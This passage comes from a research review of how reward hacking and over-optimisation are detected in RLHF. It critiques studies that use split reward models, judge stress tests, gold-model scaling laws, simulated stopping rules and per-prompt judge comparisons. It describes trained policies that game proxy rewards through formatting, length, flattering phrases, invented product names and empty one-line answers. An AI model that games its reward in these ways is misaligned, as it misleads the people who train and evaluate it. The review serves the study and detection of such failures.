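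These comparisons covered only helpfulness, so they could not show whether the policy had become harmless in a useful way. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

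They supported this diagnosis by checking the policy's scores against those of the replies in the human comparison data. Its helpfulness scores fell within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were near the top, where there was little data. A team can repeat this check at every checkpoint without new human labels. It shows when the reward model is extrapolating, but not whether the extrapolation is wrong.

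As a remedy, the team collected comparisons from its latest policies and retrained the reward model roughly once a week for about five weeks. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies in the same way on different data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model. The other used the same number, drawn in equal parts from the starting model, from best-of-N sampling and from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since both datasets were the same size, the gain must have come from using data closer to what a trained policy writes.

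### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues also tried a method that took less human labor than having people judge every checkpoint. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one (the training reward model) to train policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the other (the test reward model) only to score those policies.

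The two scores agreed closely at first. In the run that the paper highlights, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the training reward model giving the policy the higher score. The policy had started to exploit errors that only the training reward model made. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

The split cannot reveal errors that both reward models share, a limitation Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, so if they tended to choose longer replies, both reward models would probably overrate length, and their scores would rise together as the policy became wordier. A divergence between the scores is therefore a good reason to ask people to judge the policy, but agreement doesn't show that the policy is free of reward hacking.

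The method also slightly lowers reward-model accuracy, because each model gets half the data. In the summarisation project, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so halving it might lower accuracy by about one point on a similar dataset.

Early in every run, the learned reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so a policy at a KL divergence of 16 had about twice the reward gain of one at 4. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size δ to the starting policy. That policy is not yet optimised for reward, so the reward changes in proportion to δ. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to δ². The reward gain is therefore proportional to √KL.

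They suggest that this regularity might help reveal unexpected behaviour during training. A departure from the line would be worth investigating, but a run that stays on it could still involve reward hacking, because neither axis measures human preference.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes an alarm for training runs scored by a model judge. The paper defines gaming as a systematic rise in the judge's score without a corresponding rise in the true objective, which for a language model is human preference. The definition covers over-optimisation as well as reward hacking in the narrow sense.

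Their experiments used two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They trained with both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and used either GPT-4 or the larger Llama model as judge, which made 32 conditions. In each condition, they sampled answers at ten checkpoints. Three raters labelled 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 for each task. The raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.78 on every task, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

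The system combines three detectors. The first tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The second, the stress test itself, rewrites answers to see what the judge is rewarding. The third looks for correct final answers reached through invalid reasoning.

The correlation detector raises an alarm when

Δρ > μ + 2σ.

Here Δρ is the fall in the judge–human correlation from its level in an initial calibration phase, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these falls during calibration. In the summarisation runs with direct preference optimisation, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth with GPT-4 as judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with the Llama judge. The alarm went off at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 and at checkpoint 3 with the Llama judge.

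Akter and colleagues treat a decline as noticeable to humans once the human win rate falls below 50 per cent. They report that the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before that point, with the middle half of cases between two and four.

### What a falling correlation means

The correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings can fall even if the judge has not become less accurate. Suppose that human ratings capture true quality exactly, and that the judge's score is true quality plus random error. The correlation starts at 0.84, and training then makes the answers more alike, halving the standard deviation of their quality. The correlation would fall to 0.61 with no change in the judge's errors, which is as large as the entire drop in the GPT-4 runs. It is unknown whether the answers in those runs did become more alike, but training on a fixed score often narrows the range of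 what a model writes.

The summarisation project shows something similar in real data. The larger reward model agreed with people on 69.7 per cent of summary pairs from the supervised model and 62.3 per cent of those from the trained policy. People's agreement with one another also fell, from about 71 per cent to about 60, because the pairs had become harder to tell apart. The reward model's lower agreement therefore need not mean that it had deteriorated. People preferred this policy's summaries to the human-written ones.

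The correlation can also stay high while the judge becomes badly wrong. If the judge overrates every answer from the policy by two points, the correlation among those answers doesn't change. A comparison with the reference policy would catch this error.

### Problems with the early warning

Akter and colleagues say the system needs no human labels after calibration unless a trigger prompts an audit. This can't be true of the correlation detector, which needs new human ratings at each checkpoint to compare with the judge's scores. Only the rewriting test can run on the judge's scores alone.

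The alarms in the summarisation runs also came at checkpoints 3 and 4, which is hard to reconcile with the protocol. It sets aside checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms then. A team following the protocol could not have raised either alarm until checkpoint 6, and that delay of two or three checkpoints would remove most or all of a three-checkpoint lead.

Calibrating on five checkpoints also makes the limit of two standard deviations less strict than it looks. Even if nothing changed after calibration and the falls were independent and normally distributed, each later checkpoint would have about a 7 per cent chance of crossing the limit, compared with about 2 per cent if the true mean and standard deviation were known. A lead time means little without the false-alarm rate per run, because an alarm that always went off at the first checkpoint would have the longest possible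 lead time.

There are also very few human labels per checkpoint. The 32 conditions have ten checkpoints each, so 1,200 labelled pairs spread evenly would give fewer than four pairs to each of the 320 checkpoints. Four pairs are too few to show whether a win rate has fallen below 50 per cent. The win rates may come from additional judgements, but the paper doesn't give their sample size. It also doesn't identify the opponent the policy is compared with, so a win rate below 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has become worse than the model it started from.

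It isn't clear that every run declined. In a later experiment, the detectors triggered countermeasures during training, such as a penalty for exploitative formatting. The run without countermeasures had a judge–human correlation of 0.61, the same as at the end of the GPT-4 summarisation runs, and a human win rate of 52.1 per cent. If that win rate was measured at the end of training, the correlation had collapsed while the policy was still above the paper's threshold for decline.

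The countermeasures look useful. They raised the win rate to 60.4 per cent, while extra computation without the detectors raised it to only 54.2 per cent.

### Format, content and the statistic G

The rewriting test is meant to show why the judge gave an answer a high score. The system makes five versions of the answer that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps their length within 5 per cent of the original. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning differs too much from the original.

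Let Δ_fmt be the original answer's score minus the average score of the format versions, and let Δ_cnt be the same difference for the content versions. The test statistic is

G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system flags an answer if G exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen to fit human labels. The reasoning is that if an answer loses its high score when its bullet points become paragraphs, the formatting had earned the score.

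The paper gives two examples with nearly equal judge scores. A repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but 5.1 from people, with Δ_fmt at 0.31 and Δ_cnt at −0.12. A clear, concise summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people, with Δ_fmt at 0.08 and Δ_cnt at 0.15. G is about 0.35 for the summary, so the test correctly does not flag it.

For the repetitive answer, G is about 1.6, and the test flags it. G falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when one of the differences is negative, although Akter and colleagues state that it never does. If Δ_fmt had been 0.10 instead of 0.31, G would have been about −5, and the test would have passed an answer whose score still depended on its formatting.

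They also prove a lower bound on how far the judge's score exceeds the human score when G is above the threshold. The bound grows with Δ_cnt, so it is negative for the repetitive answer and does not guarantee a gap.

A more basic problem is that the content versions must keep the original meaning, so they barely change the content. A small Δ_cnt therefore doesn't show that the judge's score is insensitive to content. An accurate, well-formatted answer could get a high G simply because its format raises the judge's score. A stronger test would damage the content and check whether the score fell. Stiennon and colleagues did this by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time.

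The rewriting test is designed to detect exploitation of format. Akter and colleagues tried it on confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations, with 150 examples of each, and it caught between 12 and 18 per cent. The correlation detector, which needs human ratings, caught 67 to 71 per cent.

### Accuracy and baselines

To measure accuracy, Akter and colleagues compared the system's flags with the raters' labels. Precision is the share of flagged answers that raters also labeled as gaming, and recall is the share of answers raters labeled as gaming that the system flagged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

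The paper reports two overall F1 scores, 0.763 and 0.734. The higher one comes with the precision and recall given in the abstract, 74.2 and 78.6 per cent. All three numbers are identical to those for summarisation with GPT-4 as judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the same table. They can't also be the overall result, because the other seven combinations all score lower. The score of 0.734 is more credible, and the paper uses it when comparing methods.

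| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| **Answer length alone** | 0.534 |
| **Formatting features alone** | 0.565 |
| **Probe-based detection** | 0.651 |
| **KL regularisation** | 0.652 |
| **Disagreement among reward models** | 0.687 |
| **Correlation tracking without the rewriting test** | 0.694 |
| **Judge with a hardened prompt** | 0.700 |
| **Full system** | 0.734 |
| **Full system and hardened judge** | 0.789 |

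At the lower score, the system has a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent. Raters labelled roughly 205 of the 1,200 cases (about 17 per cent) as gaming. The system would catch about 154 of them and raise about 60 false alarms.

The full system clearly beats the simple checks on length and formatting. Its lead over correlation tracking is only 0.04, and the standard deviation across random seeds is 0.03, so it is less certain that adding the rewriting test helps. A judge prompt that is harder to exploit does about as well as correlation tracking, and combining that prompt with the full system gives the best result.

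These scores measure how well the system classifies individual answers. A team deciding whether to stop a run needs to assess the policy as a whole, which can be better than its reference even if some of its answers game the judge. The lead time is the only evidence about whole runs.

None of the baselines uses the human win rate against the reference policy. Correlation tracking already requires people to read the policy's answers at each checkpoint, so a future study could also show them the reference policy's answers to the same prompts and test whether correlation tracking or the win rate detects reward hacking first.

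## Experiments in which the true score is known

Human judgements are usually both the basis for detecting reward hacking and the only evidence of whether a detection was correct, so a team that relies on them cannot easily work out how often its detector misses hacking or raises a false alarm. Researchers have therefore replaced human judgements with a score they can compute for any answer, such as the output of a larger reward model, agreement with an answer key, or a quality curve built into a simulator. They can then count the detector's errors and measure quality at far more checkpoints than raters could judge.

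### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a design that later studies have copied. They used the InstructGPT set-up but replaced the contractors with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from that project. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

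The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A gold reward of zero therefore means a policy is, on average, as good as its reference.

They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. In both cases the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold reward well:

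R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling.

The coefficient α governs the early rise in the true score, and β governs the later decline. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score peaked further from the starting policy. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

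Gao and colleagues give the two coefficients separate explanations. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise. Picking high-scoring answers then partly means picking lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When quality and noise have equal variances, a two-point gain on the proxy brings one point of quality. Noise of this kind makes the policy fall short of the prediction, but it never makes quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

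This distinction affects which rule to use, because noise alone can trigger the gap rule, at least until the team calibrates the scores by rescaling them. Noise can't push the true win rate below half, so a flag from the sign rule is evidence of the more serious fault.

### How late a flag against the starting policy comes

We can also use the fitted curves to calculate how long the sign rule takes to raise a flag after quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues did not report the results below as measurements.

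For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β log d − β, so the reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the value of d at the peak, whatever α and β are. KL divergence is the square of d, so quality returns to the reference level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence.

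So if a policy trained by reinforcement learning is at its best at a KL divergence of 10, it does not fall to the level of its reference until about 74. Every checkpoint in between is worse than the one at 10, but the sign rule flags them only by chance. The delay is proportionally shorter in training steps because, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would return to the reference level near step 2,700.

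Sampling error adds to the delay. With 400 judgements, the sign rule with intervals flags a policy half the time only once its true win rate is down to 45 per cent. Suppose the policy's win rate against the reference peaked at 65 per cent, with about the same lead on every prompt. Measured in multiples of the peak's d, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R / R_peak = x(1 − log x).

When the win rates are converted to Bradley–Terry scores, 45 per cent corresponds to x of about 3, where the KL divergence is about nine times its value at the peak.

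With best-of-n sampling, the flag may never appear. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so quadrupling it takes many more answers. If quality peaks at 32 answers per prompt, it returns to the reference level at about 60,000. A team that chose among 300 answers would be well past the best setting but would still keep about 86 per cent of the peak gain. A flag against the starting policy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. To get an earlier flag, a team would have to change the rule or the reference policy.

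Retraining the reward model moves the whole curve. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of training, each with a fresh reward model and an equal share of the distance. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round and distances add up, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak and the return to zero both occur at k times the original distance, so the ratio between the two distances is still e. The authors expect this to fail when k is large, because their curves are unreliable at short distances.

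### The same design with newer models

The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 to see how it affects the peak.

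The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under both.

The paper also derives a ceiling on the reward gain from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

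gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain. With 300,000 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, this happens at a KL divergence of about 13. Nobody can measure p for a real model, so this threshold can't be used as a stopping rule, but it suggests scheduling human checks earlier when the reward model was trained on little data.

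The ceiling does not predict how fast quality falls after the peak. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train any policy, so they do not test the 7.4-fold delay for reinforcement learning.

### Counting false alarms in a simulator

To measure false alarms, a researcher needs runs that are known to be healthy. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) created them in a simulator of a computing cluster where many customers train models. The simulator represents each job as a curve of quality against training progress, with random noise added at every evaluation, and contains no language models.

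Their detector stops a training job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score, which could be a benchmark result or a human win rate. It compares each score with the previous checkpoint's rather than the starting policy's, so it detects a decline from the peak.

In the main test, 160 of the 200 jobs were RLHF runs. In somewhat more than half of those, quality peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it rose to the end. The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the declining runs, and 98.3 per cent of its stops were correct. The reported false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF runs was 1.5 per cent.

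That last figure is slightly too low. One of the paper's comparison methods stops every RLHF run at a fixed point, so its false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF runs must be 100 per cent, but the paper lists it as 64.5. The paper must have also counted other kinds of job, which that method never stops. Dividing EvalStop's rate by 0.645 corrects it to about 2.3 per cent, or one healthy RLHF run in 43.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the noise. The results are easier to interpret if we imagine that the evaluation score is a human win rate, because the noise would then depend on the number of judgements per checkpoint. The second and last columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

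| Standard deviation of noise | Judgements per checkpoint with that noise | Stops that were correct | Declining runs caught | Healthy RLHF runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **0.03** | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 4.5% |
| **0.05** | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 11% |
| **0.08** | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 18% |
| **0.12** | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 22% |

At 100 judgements per checkpoint, the rule would stop about one healthy run in nine. With only 17, it would stop more than one healthy run in five and still miss 30 per cent of the declining runs.

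The share of stops that are correct also depends on how common hacking is. When Zhang and colleagues cut hacking to 20 per cent of RLHF runs, 89.1 per cent of stops were still correct. They did not test lower rates. If hacking occurred in 2 per cent of runs and the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, close to the value in that test, only about 40 per cent of stops would be correct.

The number of consecutive falls required before stopping matters as much as the noise. Stopping after one fall ended 127 jobs, although only about 91 were declining. Requiring three falls ended 57, so it missed at least a third of the declining runs. The simulator evaluates each RLHF run only about six times, so a late decline leaves room for few consecutive falls.

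The results also depend a good deal on the shape of the curves. Every healthy run in the simulator keeps improving, which makes two falls in a row unlikely, but real runs often level off. If true quality stayed flat over six checkpoints, independent noise would produce two consecutive falls about half the time, and the rule would stop a run whose quality had not fallen. Zhang and colleagues modelled the declining curves on the results of Gao and colleagues, and they call replaying the detector on real training logs "the primary missing validation".

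### Dating the onset of hacking

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known flaw into the reward for real training runs. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction-following and health questions. A model judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular irrelevant feature. The four features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format.

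The first judge's score served as the true score. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

For each pair of thresholds, the study found the first training step at which the average bonus reached one threshold and the share of the highest-scoring answers with the feature reached the other. It used three thresholds for the bonus (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent), which make 12 pairs. It took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and reported the full range. The table lists these steps beside the model's scores on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

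| Task and feature | Most common onset (step) | Range over 12 pairs | Benchmark score before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions, certain words** | 116 | 115–161 | 31.7 → 27.3 |
| **Instructions, self-praise** | 478 | 478–492 | 31.7 → 23.7 |
| **Instructions, fixed format** | 301 | 301–443 | 31.7 → 27.3 |
| **Health, certain words** | 91 | 91–95 | 42.8 → 44.4 |
| **Health, blessing phrases** | 68 | 68–79 | 42.8 → 43.2 |
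| **Health, self-praise** | 460 | 460–466 | 42.8 → 36.1 |

In four of the runs, the feature spread so quickly that every pair of thresholds gave nearly the same onset. In the format run, the choice of thresholds shifts the onset by up to 142 steps. The feature spread slowly in that run because the small model had trouble producing the format even when asked for it. The exact thresholds therefore matter most when hacking develops gradually.

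Both conditions measure how common the feature is, since the average bonus is half the share of answers with the feature. They don't measure whether the answers got worse. This matters for two of the health runs, which ended with higher benchmark scores than the starting model, though below the 47.4 that training without a bonus achieved. The policy had exploited the bonus in both runs, but by these scores neither is reward hacking in the narrow sense, and a comparison with the reference policy would correctly leave them unflagged.

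The study also tested an automated detector, a language-model agent that reads training logs without access to the separate scores. Its best version's estimates of the six onsets were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the format run, where its estimate was still inside the range. Two simpler monitors each failed to detect three of the six onsets. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

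### An answer key as the true score

When questions have correct answers, comparing a model with the reference policy becomes a paired test. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for a correct answer. It rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 separate test cases fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

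The trained model got 141 cases wrong that the starting model had got right, and 4 right that it had got wrong. McNemar's test, which Sahoo and Shenk used, uses only these 145 changes. If training had made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would have a probability of less than one in 10^36. If unchanged cases count as ties, the trained model's win rate is 28.6 per cent, with an interval from about 26 to 31, so the sign rule would flag the model even with a tolerance of five points.

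Almost all the loss came from missing answers. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token limit, so responses grew until the limit cut off the last line. The experiment can't establish how much of the collapse would remain with a higher limit.

The study also shows that a known true score still involves a choice, in this case how to count missing answers. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a different score, which gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test cases, that score would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the starting model's many wrong answers cancelled most of its right ones. A fall that small could easily be chance, whereas the same policy clearly fails if a missing answer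 counts as an error.

They also propose a version of the gap rule for rewards on different scales:

regret gap = proxy gain − α · true gain.

The constant α converts true reward into proxy reward. It is fitted on the first tenth of training, when the two are assumed to rise together. That assumption looks wrong in the paper's own run. The first tenth ended at about step 47, but accuracy on a smaller test set of 84 cases had already dropped from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45. A team using this formula should first check that training was working during the period used to fit α.

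The early drop also differs from the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which quality rises before it falls. Training on a reward with no link to correctness produces no early improvement, so a comparison with the starting policy can raise a flag quickly. Such a reward may also fail the first part of the Laidlaw definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with true quality on the reference policy's answers.

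### Splitting a reward gain into style and content

A known true score shows whether a reward gain is false, but a developer also needs to know which behaviour the reward model is rewarding. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Under Attack* for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a small policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent.

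They then had the trained policy attempt problems from the following year's competition and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's solutions averaged a reward of 0.246, while the trained policy's averaged 0.641 before rephrasing and 0.472 after. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. The authors attribute that part to style and the remaining 57 per cent to content.

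This split applies the idea behind Akter and colleagues' rewriting test to the whole reward gain over a reference policy. It needs a control because rephrasing might also lower the starting policy's scores, and the reported results don't include this check. In a separate test on other solutions, rephrasing lowered the scores from a larger version of the reward model by only 0.02 on average, so a large general effect is unlikely.

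Reward attributed to "content" also does not indicate correct mathematics, since the policy solved almost no problems. A reward can survive rephrasing because the reward model gives high scores to elaborate but mistaken reasoning. The split can therefore show that at least some of a gain is spurious without establishing that the rest is real.

With a second reward model, the policy collapsed to a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step. The reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. A paraphrase of that sentence would also contain no mathematics, so the rewriting test would probably find no style component.

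These runs also show a limit of using accuracy as the true score. If a policy's accuracy starts near zero, it can fall almost no further, so a rule that checks for accuracy below the reference can miss even a total collapse. People comparing solutions from before and after the collapse would probably prefer a failed attempt to an empty sentence.

### Gold models, simulated noise and real judges

A gold reward model only approximates human preference. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's errors, human preference will peak before the gold reward does, and the fitted curves will make further training look safer than it is. The rubric study has a similar weakness because its true score comes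 from a model judge.

Simulated noise is also easier to handle than human disagreement. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels by drawing each one at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6 per cent of them. That error rate is high, but the errors are independent and most common when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, so more comparisons average them out. The relation between the amount of data and peak reward still held. The noise in EvalStop is independent from one checkpoint to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if it is correlated.

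Human raters often err in the same direction. They may share a preference for confident or long answers, and a change in the pool of raters can shift every later win rate. In the summarisation project, longer summaries gave the trained policies an advantage that collecting more judgements from the same people would not have removed.

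## Prompt-by-prompt comparisons scored by model judges

Model judges cost far less than human raters, so researchers can have one score every answer at every checkpoint. They can then look for reward hacking on individual prompts that an average might hide. But each prompt's result depends on only a couple of answers and on a judge that may be wrong.

### Labelling each change

Abahana trained small policies, about the size of GPT-2, with several methods and collected answers to the same 64 prompts from saved checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge, and GPT-4o-mini, the second judge, each rated the helpfulness of every answer from 1 to 10. Comparing each checkpoint with the next, prompt by prompt, gave 1,920 transitions.

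Abahana labels a transition by the direction in which the learned reward and the main judge's score moved:

| Label | Learned reward | Main judge's score | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable alignment** | Up | Up | 100 |
| **Reward hacking** | Up | Down | 127 |
| **Optimisation collapse** | Down | Down | 99 |
| **Proxy under-alignment** | Down | Up | 122 |
| **Conservative stagnation** | Unchanged | Unchanged | 748 |
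| **Mixed or ambiguous** | Only one of the two scores changed | Only one of the two scores changed | 724 |

Learned rewards are decimals, so an exactly unchanged reward usually means the policy gave the same answer twice. Mixed transitions are common because the judge nearly always gave whole-number ratings, so a new answer often got the same rating as the old one. A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks transitions in which the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

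In one flagged case, a user asked about tax software. The earlier checkpoint named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the main judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the second judge's from 7 to 4.

Reward hacking was most common under what Abahana calls aggressive PPO, which has no KL penalty. Of its 256 transitions, 37 (14.45 per cent) were labelled as reward hacking, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 19 per cent. The supervised models and the policies trained with direct preference optimisation had no transitions with this label.

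These rates depend heavily on how often the scores changed. Under aggressive PPO, both scores changed in 120 transitions, and 31 per cent of those were reward hacking. Under the strongest KL penalty tested, both scores changed in 35 of 128 transitions, and 34 per cent of those were reward hacking. Removing the penalty made changes more frequent but did not make each change more likely to be reward hacking.

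### How many flags would chance produce?

Even if the learned reward and the judge's score had nothing to do with each other, they would sometimes move in opposite directions. Both scores moved in 448 transitions. The reward rose in 227 of these and the judge's score fell in 226. If the two directions were independent, the expected number of reward-hacking flags would be

448 × (227/448) × (226/448) ≈ 114.5.

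Abahana observed 127 flags, and two unrelated scores would produce about 90 per cent as many. For aggressive PPO alone, the expected number is 33.6, and Abahana observed 37.

The overall excess of about 12 flags may still be real. If the 448 transitions were independent, a departure from independence this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But consecutive transitions share an answer, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were.

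The same counts suggest that the reward model may have been a poor proxy from the start. Its score moved in the same direction as the judge's in only 199 of the 448 transitions, or 44 per cent. A reward model that even loosely tracked the judge's idea of helpfulness should agree more than half the time. However, changes during training don't directly test the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy.

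The flag counts Abahana cites don't support the further claim that hacking is concentrated on particular prompts. Of the 64 prompts, 38 had at least two flags and one had five. If the 127 flags had fallen on prompts at random, about 38 prompts would still have had two or more, and the most-flagged prompt would typically have had five or six.

Chance may also explain some of the predictive success of Abahana's early-warning model, which predicts reward hacking from measurements taken before the transition. The model gave a randomly chosen hacking transition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hacking one 82 per cent of the time. The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the main judge, and a low previous learned reward also raised the predicted risk. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. An unusually high judge score tends to be followed by a lower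 one, and an unusually low reward by a higher one, and a transition is labelled as hacking when the judge score falls and the reward rises. At the study's chosen cut-off, only one warning in six was correct.

### What averaging and tolerances do to the flags

In 3 of 12 training settings, Abahana found reward hacking on individual prompts but none in the checkpoint averages. One setting had only one flag among 128 transitions. The other two had 19 and 12 flags, when about 17 and 10 would be expected if the signs were independent. These settings are therefore weak evidence that averages hide harm to a minority of prompts, though averages can do so.

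Raising the tolerance has very different effects at the two levels:

| Tolerance | Flags among 31 checkpoint transitions | Flags among 1,920 prompt transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **0.00000001** | 4 | 127 |
| **0.01** | 4 | 123 |
| **0.05** | 3 | 115 |
| **0.1** | 0 | 105 |
| **0.2** | 0 | 86 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, every checkpoint-level flag disappears, but most prompt-level flags remain. Checkpoint-level changes are averaged over 64 prompts, which makes them small relative to the tolerance. On a single prompt, the judge's score nearly always changes by at least a full point if it changes at all, so almost all the prompt-level flags that disappear must come from small changes in the learned reward. The study also applies the same tolerance to learned rewards and judge ratings, which are on unrelated scales.

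The four checkpoint-level flags were probably unreliable. If the change in the judge's score on each prompt has a standard deviation of one point, the average change over 64 prompts has a standard error of 0.125, which is larger than the tolerance that removed all four flags. The two judges' averages also moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions, close to the half expected from two unrelated judges. The judges conflicted much less often on individual prompts, where the second judge's score moved in the opposite direction to the first's in only 15 of the 127 reward-hacking transitions.

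Abahana acknowledges its small scale and lack of human raters. Because it compares successive checkpoints, its flags also can't show whether a policy became worse than the supervised model.

### Measuring against the supervised model

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses the supervised model as the fixed reference. The main experiments trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family served as the judge.

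Two of the team's several automated rewards matter most here. The outcome-only reward checks whether the policy refused when it should have, but not the quality of its answer. The answer-aware reward also gives points for words that appear in a reference answer. Neither is learned from human comparisons, so only the sign rule applies.

Write y_RL for the trained policy's answer, y_SFT for the supervised model's answer to the same question, r for the reward, and s for the judge's score from 0 to 10. The study has four measures:

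hacking rate = Pr[ judge labels y_RL as hacking ],

newly rewarded failure rate = Pr[ judge labels y_RL as hacking, given r(y_RL) > r(y_SFT) ],

reward–oracle gap = average of s(y_RL) − s(y_SFT),

worse rate = Pr[ s(y_RL) < s(y_SFT) ].

The judge, called the "oracle" in the study, applies the hacking label to answers that needlessly refuse, ignore the question or fall back on a template. The reward–oracle gap is the judge's estimate of how much better or worse the trained policy is than its reference, and it does not include the reward. Reward hacking in the narrow sense therefore means that this gap is negative while the reward has risen.

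### New failures and inherited ones

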